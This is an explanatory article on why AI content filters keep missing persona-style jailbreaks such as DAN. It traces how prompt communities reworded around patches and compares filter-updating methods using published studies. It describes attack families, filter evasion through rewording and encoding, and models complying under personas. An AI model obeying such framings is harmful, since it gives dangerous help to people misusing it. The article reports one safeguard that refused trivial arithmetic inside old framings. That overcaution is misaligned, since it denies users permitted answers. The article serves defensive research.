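# Why updated content filters still miss persona and other instruction-style jailbreaks

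## What a provider's filter does and what an update can change

Companies that offer AI chat models try to keep them from helping with weapons, malware, fraud and similar things. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. Some jailbreaks are computed strings of odd characters, but instruction-style jailbreaks use ordinary language to tell the model how to behave, so anyone who can write can try one. The best known are persona attacks, which have circulated since late 2022. They give the model a role, or claim one for the user, that makes the forbidden help seem proper.

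Providers use content filters, which are separate models that check the chat model's input, its output, or both. When somebody finds a way past a filter, the provider updates it, and before long somebody finds another wording that gets through. Many updates stop the technique they target. It is harder to say which techniques they still miss, and that depends a good deal on what the provider changed.

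### Two lines of defence

In the older defence, the developer trains the chat model itself to decline harmful requests. The other defence is an external classifier, or filter, a separate model that labels a prompt, an answer or both as allowed or blocked without changing the chat model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available filter, checks only the prompt, before the chat model responds. Other filters check the answer, and an exchange classifier assesses the answer together with the conversation that produced it. When a filter flags something, the provider can refuse outright or send the request to a less capable model, known as a fallback.

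Large providers use both defences and add slower ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection, which looks for misuse after the fact. Anthropic also counts access controls among the layers for its Fable 5 model.

A provider can change its filter more quickly than its chat model. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, point out that retraining a frontier chat model takes so much time and money that its refusals often lag months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A filter is far smaller (the smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* has 0.8 billion parameters) and makes one kind of decision. Retraining a chat model may also alter how it codes or translates, so the developer has to test those abilities again, while a new filter can only change what gets blocked.

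Trained refusals do improve, but the big improvements tend to come with a new model, and a provider that learns of a new jailbreak cannot wait for one. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Framing and request

A jailbreak prompt combines a reusable framing with a harmful request. Piet and colleagues call these the exploit and the payload. People can share a framing and put their own requests into it. A technique that works for a whole class of harmful requests is called a universal jailbreak, and providers worry about these most.

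A persona framing affects the chat model and the filter differently, and its effect on the chat model is large. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 1,100 pairings of a persona instruction with a harmful question. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions came without a persona. They suggest that training settles a model into a default assistant character but holds it there only loosely, so a persona prompt pulls it away. As evidence, they report that shifting the models' internal activity back towards the assistant character made harmful answers much rarer.

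One might suppose that the framing hides the harm from the model. It mostly does not, at least in the small open models that Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examined. They put harmful requests into four role-play framings, and average refusal rates fell from between 41.0% and 99.4%, depending on model and test set, to between 0% and 10.4%. (For three of the four models the framed version also lacked a standard opening instruction, so the framing may not account for the whole drop.)

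They then paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured how far the model's internal activity differed between the two, on a scale where the difference without any framing is 1. In three of the models, when a framing had broken the refusal, the difference stayed at 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request but fell to 0.09 to 0.14 at the point where the answer begins. When the model refused despite the framing, the difference at that point was 0.26 to 0.30. So the model's activity still reflects the harm in the request, but this no longer stops the model from answering. Editing the activity at the start of the answer restored refusals, in some settings for every request, though the researchers built and tested those particular edits on the same requests.

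Both studies used open models far less capable than today's best. The direction of the effect is therefore more useful than the percentages, which are weak evidence of how a commercial model would perform in late 2026.

The filter only sorts text, so it has no assistant character for a persona prompt to change. The framing instead makes the request a small part of a long passage, most of which looks like fiction or ordinary professional talk. *GLiGuard* (2026) examines harmful prompts that its filter passed as safe, and several had elaborate stories or personas whose length and polish "appear to dilute the harm signal". This explanation comes from reading examples, not from a controlled measurement, but it fits how such filters learn. Other missed prompts were harmless alone but harmful in the context of a conversation that the filter never received.

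A working jailbreak therefore has to both avoid triggering the filter and get the chat model to comply. A framing can do either one and fail at the other.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most filters give each text a score that rises with how likely the text is to be harmful. The provider picks a threshold, and the filter blocks everything that scores at or above it. The threshold affects both the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items the filter blocks, and the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful items it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

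Lowering a filter's threshold enough to catch a persona prompt that slipped through also tends to block more harmless requests. Because harmful requests are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most blocks wrong. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 950 of those and misses 50. If it also blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, that adds 9,990 wrong blocks, and only about one block in eleven or twelve is correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it wrongly blocks 999 requests, and roughly half of its blocks are correct.

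In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, then

share of blocks that are correct = p × (1 − FNR) / [p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR]

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. When p is tiny, the false positive rate dominates the result.

If the provider lowers the threshold of the filter with the 0.1% rate until that rate reaches 1%, the filter can catch at most 50 more requests, the ones it was missing. It will also block 8,991 more harmless requests, or about 180 for each extra catch even if it catches all 50.

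Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same arithmetic to software that watches computer systems for intruders. If 2 in every 100,000 records are suspicious, even a detector that catches them all needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example close to the one above. If 1 in 1,000 interactions is an attack, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets through 99.9% of harmless traffic is right in 47.4% of its interventions. Axelsson feared that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms, but a chat filter acts by itself, so its false alarms affect users directly.

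This is why overall accuracy is a poor guide to a filter. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports a safety classifier that caught 40.0% of harmful items at a 1% false positive rate, but only 13.8% when it reasoned in writing before deciding, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy. It is more sensible to fix the false positive rate first and then measure how much the filter catches. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, setting thresholds so that their filters would block 0.1% of a public collection of real chats. By comparison, *HaloGuard 1.0* averages a 4.3% false positive rate and a 9.5% false negative rate over seven benchmarks. On the million requests above, 4.3% would mean about 43,000 false alarms. The real number would probably be lower, because benchmarks contain more borderline items than everyday traffic does, but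 it would have to be much lower to be acceptable.

Providers sometimes accept false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the filter deliberately blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter than in any earlier launch. A fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. A company can accept this many false alarms in a few dangerous fields, but it could hardly do so for every subject people ask a chatbot about.

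### What an update can change

"We updated the filter" can mean any of five things, alone or together.

1. The training examples: the provider adds prompts that the filter got wrong, correctly labelled, and retrains it.
2. The written rules: the provider rewrites the filter's constitution, the rules on what to block and allow from which it generates training examples, or edits a policy that the filter reads directly.
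3. The threshold: the provider blocks at a lower or higher score and leaves the filter itself alone.
4. What the filter gets to see: the provider feeds it the answer as well as the prompt, or earlier conversations, or the chat model's internal activity.
5. The layers around it: the provider adds a second filter, sets stricter limits for risky accounts, or strengthens the monitoring that happens afterwards.

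Moving the threshold is the quickest of these and the most limited, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. If a harmful request inside a persona scores lower than an innocent ghost story, any threshold that blocks the request also blocks the story. To separate them, the provider has to change how the filter scores, through its examples, its rules or its input.

If the provider adds only harmful persona prompts to the training data, the retrained filter may start to treat role-play itself as a sign of harm. The provider can prevent this by also adding similar prompts that are harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the intent. Of its 1.26 million records, 47.9% are harmless prompts close to the boundary with harmful ones, and 35% are harmful.

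How quickly a change to the written rules takes effect depends on the type of filter. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier never receives the policy. It infers one from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such an update, in which staff rewrote the constitution, produced new training data from it, retrained the filter and tested the result. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the policy as part of its input and reasons about it, so a developer can edit a paragraph of the policy and see the effect at once. It is slower and needs more computing power, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it.

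Changing what a filter reads and the system around it gets less attention than retraining, but it may matter more against personas, because dangerous instructions in an answer are dangerous whichever persona the model adopts. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. For Astra, it improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations and made them stricter for accounts it considers high-risk. Adding a second filter also makes false alarms from the first one more tolerable. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a first filter that used little compute could send about 10% of traffic to a better one, because a flag at the first stage led to a closer check rather than a refusal.

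### Three meanings of "fails after an update"

People who say that a filter still fails after an update may mean that the same technique still works, that a reworded version works, or that an unrelated technique works. Each complaint needs different evidence.

If the same technique still works after the update, the update has failed at its task. This failure is the easiest to test for because the provider can replay the old prompts. OpenAI describes regression testing of this kind, meant to confirm that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing remain covered.

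If a reworded version works, the filter has learned something too narrow, perhaps the phrases of one popular prompt and not the idea behind it. A provider can aim for broader coverage, but Axelsson warned that making an intrusion pattern more general, to catch more variations, raises the risk of false alarms. For example, a filter that blocks every story with an amoral narrator will also block many novelists. Researchers also have no agreed line at which a rewording becomes a new technique, so two of them could disagree about the same prompt.

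If an update targets personas and somebody then gets through by encoding the request, the defence as a whole has failed, but the update has not. The underlying problem is called distribution shift, in which inputs change over time until they no longer resemble the filter's training data. Piet and colleagues distinguish gradual drift, which a filter can follow by regular retraining on its own labels, from wholly novel attacks, where that method fails. *Rapid Response* (2024) likewise tests retrained filters separately on jailbreaks that resemble the new training examples and on jailbreaks that do not. A single combined success rate could hide that a filter works very well on one kind and fails on the other.

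In any of the three senses, a jailbreak that "works" may achieve a lot or very little. Anthropic distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones. Rewording a prompt to get a routine debugging answer that the filter should have blocked technically counts as one failure of the update, and so does a universal jailbreak for building exploits.

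## 2022 to 2023: persona prompts spread and fixed filters fell behind

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users started looking for ways round its refusals almost at once. The best-known persona dates from the following month. According to the Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old student who gave only the name Walker posted a prompt on Reddit that had ChatGPT play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character free of the usual rules. Walker got the idea from a forum where users showed one another how to make the chatbot imitate other things, such as a computer terminal. The post rose to the top of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, and other users copied and built on it.

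Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was blocking it. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, though its technology chief, Mira Murati, had told the newspaper in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. Users changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0, which appeared in February 2023, added an invented penalty for breaking character and went viral. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) found that later versions of DAN succeeded more often than earlier ones, and attributed this to OpenAI having begun to block the earlier versions.

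Within three months of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI was updating it to block jailbreak prompts, and users were rewording the prompts to get around the updates. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had changed the chat model, a filter or both.

Jailbreak prompts soon became easier to share. Fortune (2023) profiled Alex Albert, who set up the website Jailbreak Chat early that year. Visitors could add their own prompts, try other people's and vote them up or down according to how well they worked. Newcomers no longer had to write their own prompts or read a forum to find them. The votes also gave researchers a record of which prompts were popular and when.

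### Who shared the prompts

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts shared online. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord chat servers and prompt-sharing websites, and in open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on tags from the platforms' users.

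Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, and shared nine each on average. The most active account produced 36 over 250 days on three Discord servers. It moved quickly from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to newer models such as GPT-4.

To see how the prompts were related, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs whose similarity exceeded 0.5 and ran a standard algorithm to find clusters. This gave 131 "communities". About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average, while the 11 larger ones lasted 208 days and spread across seven sources. The likely reason is that people pass on what works and make variants of it. (Because the method compares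 spelling and not ideas, a thoroughly reworded DAN could land in a different community, so 131 is a count of text families and not of techniques.)

The community around the original DAN was the earliest and spread the most widely. It stopped spreading after October 2023, which the researchers tentatively attribute to OpenAI's patches. The next most prominent community combined the persona with several other kinds of persuasion, and its prompts averaged 934 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 426 for the original. Jailbreak prompts in general were 1.5 times as long as ordinary ones, and their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models. Users may have been responding to the updates, but three matching months are weak evidence. The correlation between prompt length and success was weak, at 0.156, and not statistically significant.

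In comments, users in one community that began on Discord asked others not to post its prompts publicly, to avoid detection by the provider. The prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit, so a provider that collected its training examples from public sites would have had none from this community for more than three months.

From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreak prompts in the collection. Reddit's dedicated jailbreak forum also grew, from 13,500 accounts when Shen and colleagues studied it to over 229,000 users by the time Reddit banned it in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

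They also converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. Most jailbreaks lay close to harmless prompts about games, players and stories, many of which also ask ChatGPT to play a character. A filter based on general subject and style will therefore have trouble telling the two apart.

### What updates and filters achieved in 2023

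For their main experiment, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 larger communities and combined them with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They tried each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model, and counted an attempt as a success if the model actually answered the question. The average success rate on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was 68.5%.

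That figure should be read with care, because the same model answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak. The 13 areas include legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, where it seldom refused. The questions about illegal activity are a better guide to what jailbreaks added. The model answered 5.3% of them without a jailbreak, 51.7% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

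The team then repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5 and added 129 prompts from the smaller communities. The table gives success rates.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain questions | Larger communities, average | Larger communities, best prompt | Smaller communities, average | Smaller communities, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
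| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June update made almost no difference. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) found a similar result with a single popular persona prompt, which got answers from GPT-3.5 100% of the time in March and 96% in June. The effect of OpenAI's updates varied by model, however, and on GPT-4 the rate fell from 78% to 31% over the same months.

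By contrast, the November update brought 71% of the larger communities' prompts below a 10% success rate, including those that had worked best before. The model still answered plain questions as often as before, but it refused to add one and one when the sum came inside one of the old framings. The new refusals were therefore a reaction to the framing rather than greater caution about the requests themselves. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts, but they could not see whether it was a separate filter or new training for the chat model.

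People can respond to a safeguard that recognises framings by changing the framing, and the researchers tested this too. Automatic rewording raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to between 51.7% and 85.7%, depending on the method. The average over all prompts rose from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%. It usually took fewer than ten attempts to beat the original prompt's rate.

The update stopped the great majority of the known prompts, and even the reworded ones succeeded, on average, little more than half as often as the originals had in March. But some rewordings restored most of the original success rate, and three prompts from the smaller communities, which the provider had probably seen less often, still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) reports a similar decline around an update in February 2024, when all but one of the attacks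 it tracked on GPT-3.5 became less successful.

Separate filters did much worse. Shen and colleagues tried three with the March version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which sorts text into categories such as hate and violence, checked the answers. A filter from the OpenChatKit project checked both questions and answers. Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails toolkit used a language model to check the questions.

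| Filter | Average success rate with the filter (68.5% without) | Best prompt's success rate with the filter (99.4% without) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| OpenChatKit moderation model | 65.5% | 96.3% |
| NeMo-Guardrails | 66.6% | 97.0% |

OpenAI's endpoint did well only against the most effective prompt, and even there its effect was uneven. It cut that prompt's success on health questions from 97.3% to 14.0%, but on malware only from 100% to 80.7%. A safeguard should block more of the malware than the health answers. When users asked the health questions plainly, the endpoint removed none of the model's answers, so it must have reacted to something the framing added to them. That may have been coarse language, since some of the popular framings called for profanity and the endpoint screened for hate and harassment, but the researchers did not test this.

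The paper attributes the poor results to the filters' training data, and cites an answer that gave harmful suggestions without any openly hateful words. None of the three filters was trained on a collection of current jailbreaks like the one in the paper. The test shows that the ready-made filters of 2023 did little against persona prompts, but it is much weaker evidence of what a filter could do with suitable training. It also gives no false positive rates, so it is unclear how much harmless text stricter thresholds would have blocked.

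Many filters still don't learn after release. *DARWIN* (2026) describes the leading openly available ones as trained on fixed datasets and not changed once in use.

### Retraining a filter every week

Piet and colleagues studied what happens when a filter keeps learning. Their dataset covers nearly the same period, February to December 2023, and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, all dated. The harmless queries come from a public collection of real chats, from which the team removed 54 jailbreaks.

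About 900 of the jailbreaks come from the collection by Shen and colleagues. Many of the prompts that users had tagged as jailbreaks there were long role-play stories written for one purpose, often sexual, and could not be reused with other requests. Piet and colleagues wanted universal jailbreaks, so they removed these. The other 3,000 come from Albert's website. For each day, the team drew ten prompts at random, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, to imitate what novices and enthusiasts would have picked. They then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that a filter could not do well by memorising requests.

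First they trained a filter on the first month's data and did not update it. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless queries, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

Their remedy is self-training, in which the filter labels its own training data:

1. People label the first month of traffic, and the team trains a filter on it.
2. During the following week, the filter labels every new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless.
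3. The team adds these prompts to the training set and treats the filter's labels as correct.
4. They train a new filter on the enlarged set. It takes over for the next week, and the process repeats from step 2.

In symbols, if f(t) is the filter in week t and D(t) is the data behind it, then

D(t+1) = D(t) together with all pairs (x, f(t)(x)) for the prompts x of week t

and f(t+1) is the filter trained on D(t+1). No person labels anything after the first month.

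A filter can learn from its own labels because popular jailbreaks change a little at a time. Suppose somebody alters a familiar persona prompt. The filter gives the new version a slightly lower score, but the score is still above the threshold, so the filter labels it a jailbreak. After retraining, the altered version is a known example, and the next alteration is again only a small step away. But if a new technique resembles nothing in the training set, the filter labels its prompts harmless, and retraining on those labels teaches the next version to let them through.

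The first case dominated on this dataset. After the first month, the average false negative rate was about 4% for the fixed filter and 0.3% for the self-trained one, at the same 0.1% false positive rate. Retraining every week with correct human labels also gave 0.3%, so the filter's own labels worked as well as human ones. A rate of 0.1% on 19,650 harmless queries is only about 20 false alarms, and 0.3% of 3,900 jailbreaks is only about a dozen misses. The difference between the fixed filter and the retrained one is large enough to trust, but these counts are too small to make the last decimal place of the rates reliable.

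The method also depended on a good start. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each filter caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Filter and starting data | Never retrained | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model, one month labelled | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Same model, one week labelled | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama, a model about a third the size, one month labelled | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
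| 3-billion-parameter model with only its last layer trained, one month labelled | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In two of the four rows, a filter retrained on its own labels did worse than one that wasn't retrained. With human labels, every version reached at least 99.7%, so the weaker filters could learn the new jailbreaks, but their own labels weren't accurate enough to train on. Retraining only on the prompts the filter classified with the least confidence, to save computing, did not work well either. With half the data, the filter caught 97.8%, slightly less than with no retraining.

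For comparison, the team ran PromptGuard, a small filter from Meta, on the same data. It missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. It can process at most 512 tokens at once, so the team had to split longer prompts into pieces. The average jailbreak of 2023 exceeded that limit, at 555 tokens.

### Testing what a framing does

Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring, to detect techniques unlike anything in the training set. It needs no training examples because it tests how a prompt's framing affects a chat model instead of checking what the prompt looks like.

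When OpenAI's moderation service flags an answer as harmful, the system takes the prompt that produced it and uses a language model to separate the framing from the request. The model separates them correctly about 95% of the time. The system then puts ten known harmful questions into the framing, one at a time, and sends each resulting prompt to a small chat model. Each question covers a different kind of harm, and the team chose questions that the small model normally refuses. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the framing as a universal jailbreak.

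Counting kinds of harm, not just harmful answers, avoids a common confusion between prompts that repeat one harm and prompts that unlock many questions. A long prompt written for one purpose may produce a harmful answer every time because the model ignores the inserted question and continues the original story. All ten answers then show the same kind of harm, so the count is one. An ordinary framing leads to refusals, and only a framing that unlocks other questions produces a variety of harms.

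Active monitoring can find new attacks because a universal jailbreak has to unlock harmful questions to be useful, even if someone changes every word of its framing. The team tested active monitoring and the self-trained filter on prompts from two automatic attack methods that were absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that had produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% for one method and 79% for the other, while the self-trained filter caught 10% and 14%. Neither attack uses a persona written by a person, so the result supports the principle more than it predicts how often active monitoring would catch a new persona prompt like DAN.

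On the ordinary jailbreaks in the dataset, the self-trained filter did better. It caught 99.8% of all jailbreaks, while active monitoring caught 95.9% of those that produced harmful answers, at a 1% false positive rate. But the two methods make different mistakes, and active monitoring caught three quarters of the jailbreaks that got past the filter and produced harmful answers. Analysts could review what it catches and add new techniques to the filter's training data with correct labels, which self-training alone can't do.

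The system begins with the moderation service, so it never tests a harmful answer that the service passes, and the 2023 results above suggest that calm, practical answers about malware could be among those. A framing might also work on a powerful chat model but fail on the small one used for testing, for instance because the small model can't process a long prompt properly. The team saw something like this when very long jailbreaks filled the small model's memory and it returned little or nothing. Because each suspicious prompt takes ten more trials, the system is better suited to finding threats afterwards than to blocking them as they arrive.

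### What the slow drift shows

Piet and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who does not know about the filter or does not try to get around it. This assumption matters more than any of the percentages for judging whether updated filters can withstand attacks.

The people who wrote these prompts in 2023 tested them on ChatGPT, keeping wordings it complied with and dropping those it refused. The filter in the study did not exist yet, so nothing pushed their prompts towards wordings it would miss. The slow drift measures how fast jailbreaks changed for other reasons.

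The way the team built the dataset probably slows the drift further. The 3,000 jailbreaks from Albert's website are repeated draws from only 76 framings, so each framing appears about 40 times on average, with different requests. In most weeks, then, much of the filter's input used a framing that had appeared before. Shen and colleagues note that the website stopped updating after May 2023. Piet and colleagues count each framing as new from the day its votes peaked, which could be long after it was posted. If both are right, much of the change in the later months of the website data came from shifts in popularity among prompts written by spring. The 900 jailbreaks from elsewhere do not have this problem, but they are less than a quarter of the total.

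A filter that retrains every week is still useful to a provider, because many people who try a jailbreak copy a popular one, and the filter can keep up with copies with almost no labelling. The fixed filter got worse even though nobody was trying to beat it, so a provider that never updates its filter should expect the same.

People who do respond to a block adapt faster than this. Redditors had DAN working again within weeks of its first failures, and rewording usually beat OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard in fewer than ten attempts. One person can make ten attempts in an afternoon, long before the next weekly retraining. The self-trained filter might resist rewording better than OpenAI's safeguard because it trains on many variants, but Piet and colleagues did not test this.

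Malware detectors have faced gradual change and deliberate evasion for longer than jailbreak detectors have, and research on them suggests that an ability to handle the first does not imply an ability to handle the second. *REPLICANT* (2026) found the two abilities "largely orthogonal", meaning that progress on one brought little on the other. The gap also remains in jailbreak research. Neither the theorems nor the tests in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) cover an attacker who watches the detector and adapts to it.

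### Attacks unlike the training data

A fixed filter can also fail against attacks that differ sharply from its training data from the start, whether or not the attacker knows about the filter. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how much such attacks hurt a fixed filter in *AdaptiveGuard*. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company that was replacing a menu-driven customer assistant with one built on a language model. Transurban's engineers had found that existing filters could not adapt to new attacks.

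In one paper's test, LlamaGuard, a widely used filter from Meta, caught 72% of 100 harmful prompts written in plain language. It caught 50% when a template with an invented role surrounded the request, 20% when the request was inside computer code and 12% when it was encoded. The paper's summary gives the 12% figure as the low point for "unseen attacks", which is easy to misread as a result about personas. The persona-like template reduced detection far less than encoding did, and it also broke up the text of the request, so even the fall from 72% to 50% is not due to role-play alone.

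Their own system, AdaptiveGuard, tries to notice when a prompt is unlike its training data and then learns from it. It uses GPT-2, a language model with 137 million parameters that is tiny by current standards. The model turns each prompt x into a list of numbers f(x), and the team calculates the average list for safe training prompts and for unsafe ones. For a new prompt, the system calculates the distance to each average:

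d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Here μ is the average for the safe or the unsafe class, and Σ describes how widely the training prompts spread in each direction. Dividing by that spread gives more weight to deviations in directions where training prompts hardly vary. If a prompt's distance to the nearer average is above a threshold, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and updates the filter with it. The update changes only a small set of added parameters, so that the filter keeps most of what it had already learned.

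In a test with 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the system flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The team then trained the filter on one prompt at a time. It reached its best performance on each type after a median of two updates, against four for LlamaGuard trained the same way. When a single filter learned all ten types in sequence, it caught every held-out example of DAN and of another well-known persona. Encoded prompts and prompts in Zulu took longer to learn. When training on each type stopped once the filter had reached 95%, its final scores were 86% on encoded prompts and 92% on Zulu prompts.

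These numbers are impressive for such a small model and suggest that a known persona is one of the easier things for a filter to learn. But the held-out DAN prompts used the same framing as the training prompts, with different requests inside, so a filter can pass the test by recognising a fixed block of text. The test is equivalent to replaying an old jailbreak after an update. It doesn't show how the filter would do on a DAN prompt rewritten to get past it.

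The test on harmless prompts was also easy. The team trained the filter on prompts of under 100 characters because customers of Transurban, a toll company, write short questions. A typical persona prompt runs to hundreds of words, so its length alone might make it look unfamiliar to the filter, and every unfamiliar prompt the filter learned from in these experiments was a jailbreak. Transurban's customers rarely send long pieces of fiction, but users of a general chatbot often do. Yang and colleagues checked that the filter kept its performance on ordinary prompts after the updates, but they did not test it on long, harmless stories about characters who obey no rules.

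## 2024: retraining a filter from a handful of examples

The weekly self-training that Piet and colleagues tested works when jailbreaks change slowly, but it does little for a provider that has just discovered an unfamiliar technique and has only one or two examples of it. Alwin Peng and colleagues, from Anthropic, New York University and the research programme MATS, addressed this problem in *Rapid Response*, published in November 2024.

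People had publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of release. A decade of research on protecting image classifiers from deliberately altered pictures had produced thousands of papers but little progress. Peng and colleagues therefore proposed that providers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, rather than seek a filter that never fails. Providers would watch for new jailbreaks and, soon after seeing a few examples, block the whole family of similar attacks.

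Retraining a filter after an attack works better against some kinds of misuse than others. It comes too late if a single answer can cause great harm, but if someone needs the model's help repeatedly over weeks, the provider may close the gap before they do much harm.

### From one example to a thousand

The procedure has five steps:

1. The provider finds a prompt that produced a harmful answer. Peng and colleagues assume that it can check answers thoroughly only after sending them, because thorough checks are slow and expensive.
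2. A language model writes many variants of the prompt, keeping its strategy but asking for different harmful things. The team generated 1,000 variants for each family of attack.
3. The provider trains the filter on the original prompts and their variants, together with an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. It adjusts the filter's threshold so that the system refuses the same share of requests as before.
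5. It puts the new filter into service and waits for the next jailbreak.

Without the fourth step, the filter could appear to improve simply by blocking more of everything.

The variants are included because a filter trained on one prompt can succeed by memorising it. They change the request but keep the strategy, which is meant to make the filter more likely to learn the strategy. To measure the benefit, the team trained one filter on the observed jailbreaks alone, repeated until the training set was as large as the one with variants. On average, 12% of test attacks still succeeded against that filter. With the full set of variants, about 1.3% did.

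Some variants came out harmless. One was supposed to ask for a bomb made from household items, but asked for a device to warn a community of an emergency. If a prompt like that stays in the training set labelled as a jailbreak, the filter is more likely to treat the framing itself as a sign of harm.

### Why fine-tuning did best

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the examples and variants:

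- **Text patterns.** A language model writes search patterns that match the known jailbreaks, and the system blocks any prompt that matches one.
- **Embeddings.** A simple statistical classifier separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts, using the lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
- **Examples in the filter's input.** The filter receives the five known jailbreaks most similar to the new prompt, without any retraining.
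- **A defensive reminder.** A language model writes a short text that the system adds to users' prompts, to steer the chat model away from complying.
- **Fine-tuning.** The provider retrains the filter itself, in this case Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters.

All five methods reduced the success rate of attacks. Fine-tuning reduced it most and caused the smallest rise in refusals of harmless requests. Text patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example per family, but they lost much more of their effect when the attacks changed.

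The generated variants helped fine-tuning far more than they helped the other methods. They cut attack success roughly in half for text patterns and embeddings, and about ninefold for fine-tuning. The defensive reminder worked better than fine-tuning without variants, but adding them barely improved it. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped the fine-tuned filter, with attack success about 40% lower for the strongest model than for the weakest, but made little difference to the other methods.

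The experiments do not isolate the reason, but a likely one is that fine-tuning can change more than the other two methods can. It starts with a model that already recognises much harmful text, and it can alter how that model processes a prompt. Adding text patterns only lengthens the list of wordings to match, and the embedding classifier can only reweight numbers that another model has already fixed, so a thousand versions of the same idea do little to improve either method.

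Fine-tuning can also damage what a filter already knows. Peng and colleagues therefore trained only a small set of added parameters, as Yang and colleagues later did with AdaptiveGuard. After AdaptiveGuard had learned new attacks this way, its score on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts was 85%, compared with 80% when the team retrained everything. (The score, called F1, combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of blocks that were correct.)

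### What "unseen" meant in the benchmark

The team tested the methods on six families of attack: prompts that an attacking model rewrites until one works, requests nested inside another task, instructions that tell the model to change its behaviour, very long prompts filled with examples of harmful answers, conversations that escalate gradually, and encoded requests. The filter protected GPT-4o and two small open models. The training set and the two test sets each used a different group of 100 harmful requests, so memorizing the training requests would not be enough for the filter to pass the tests.

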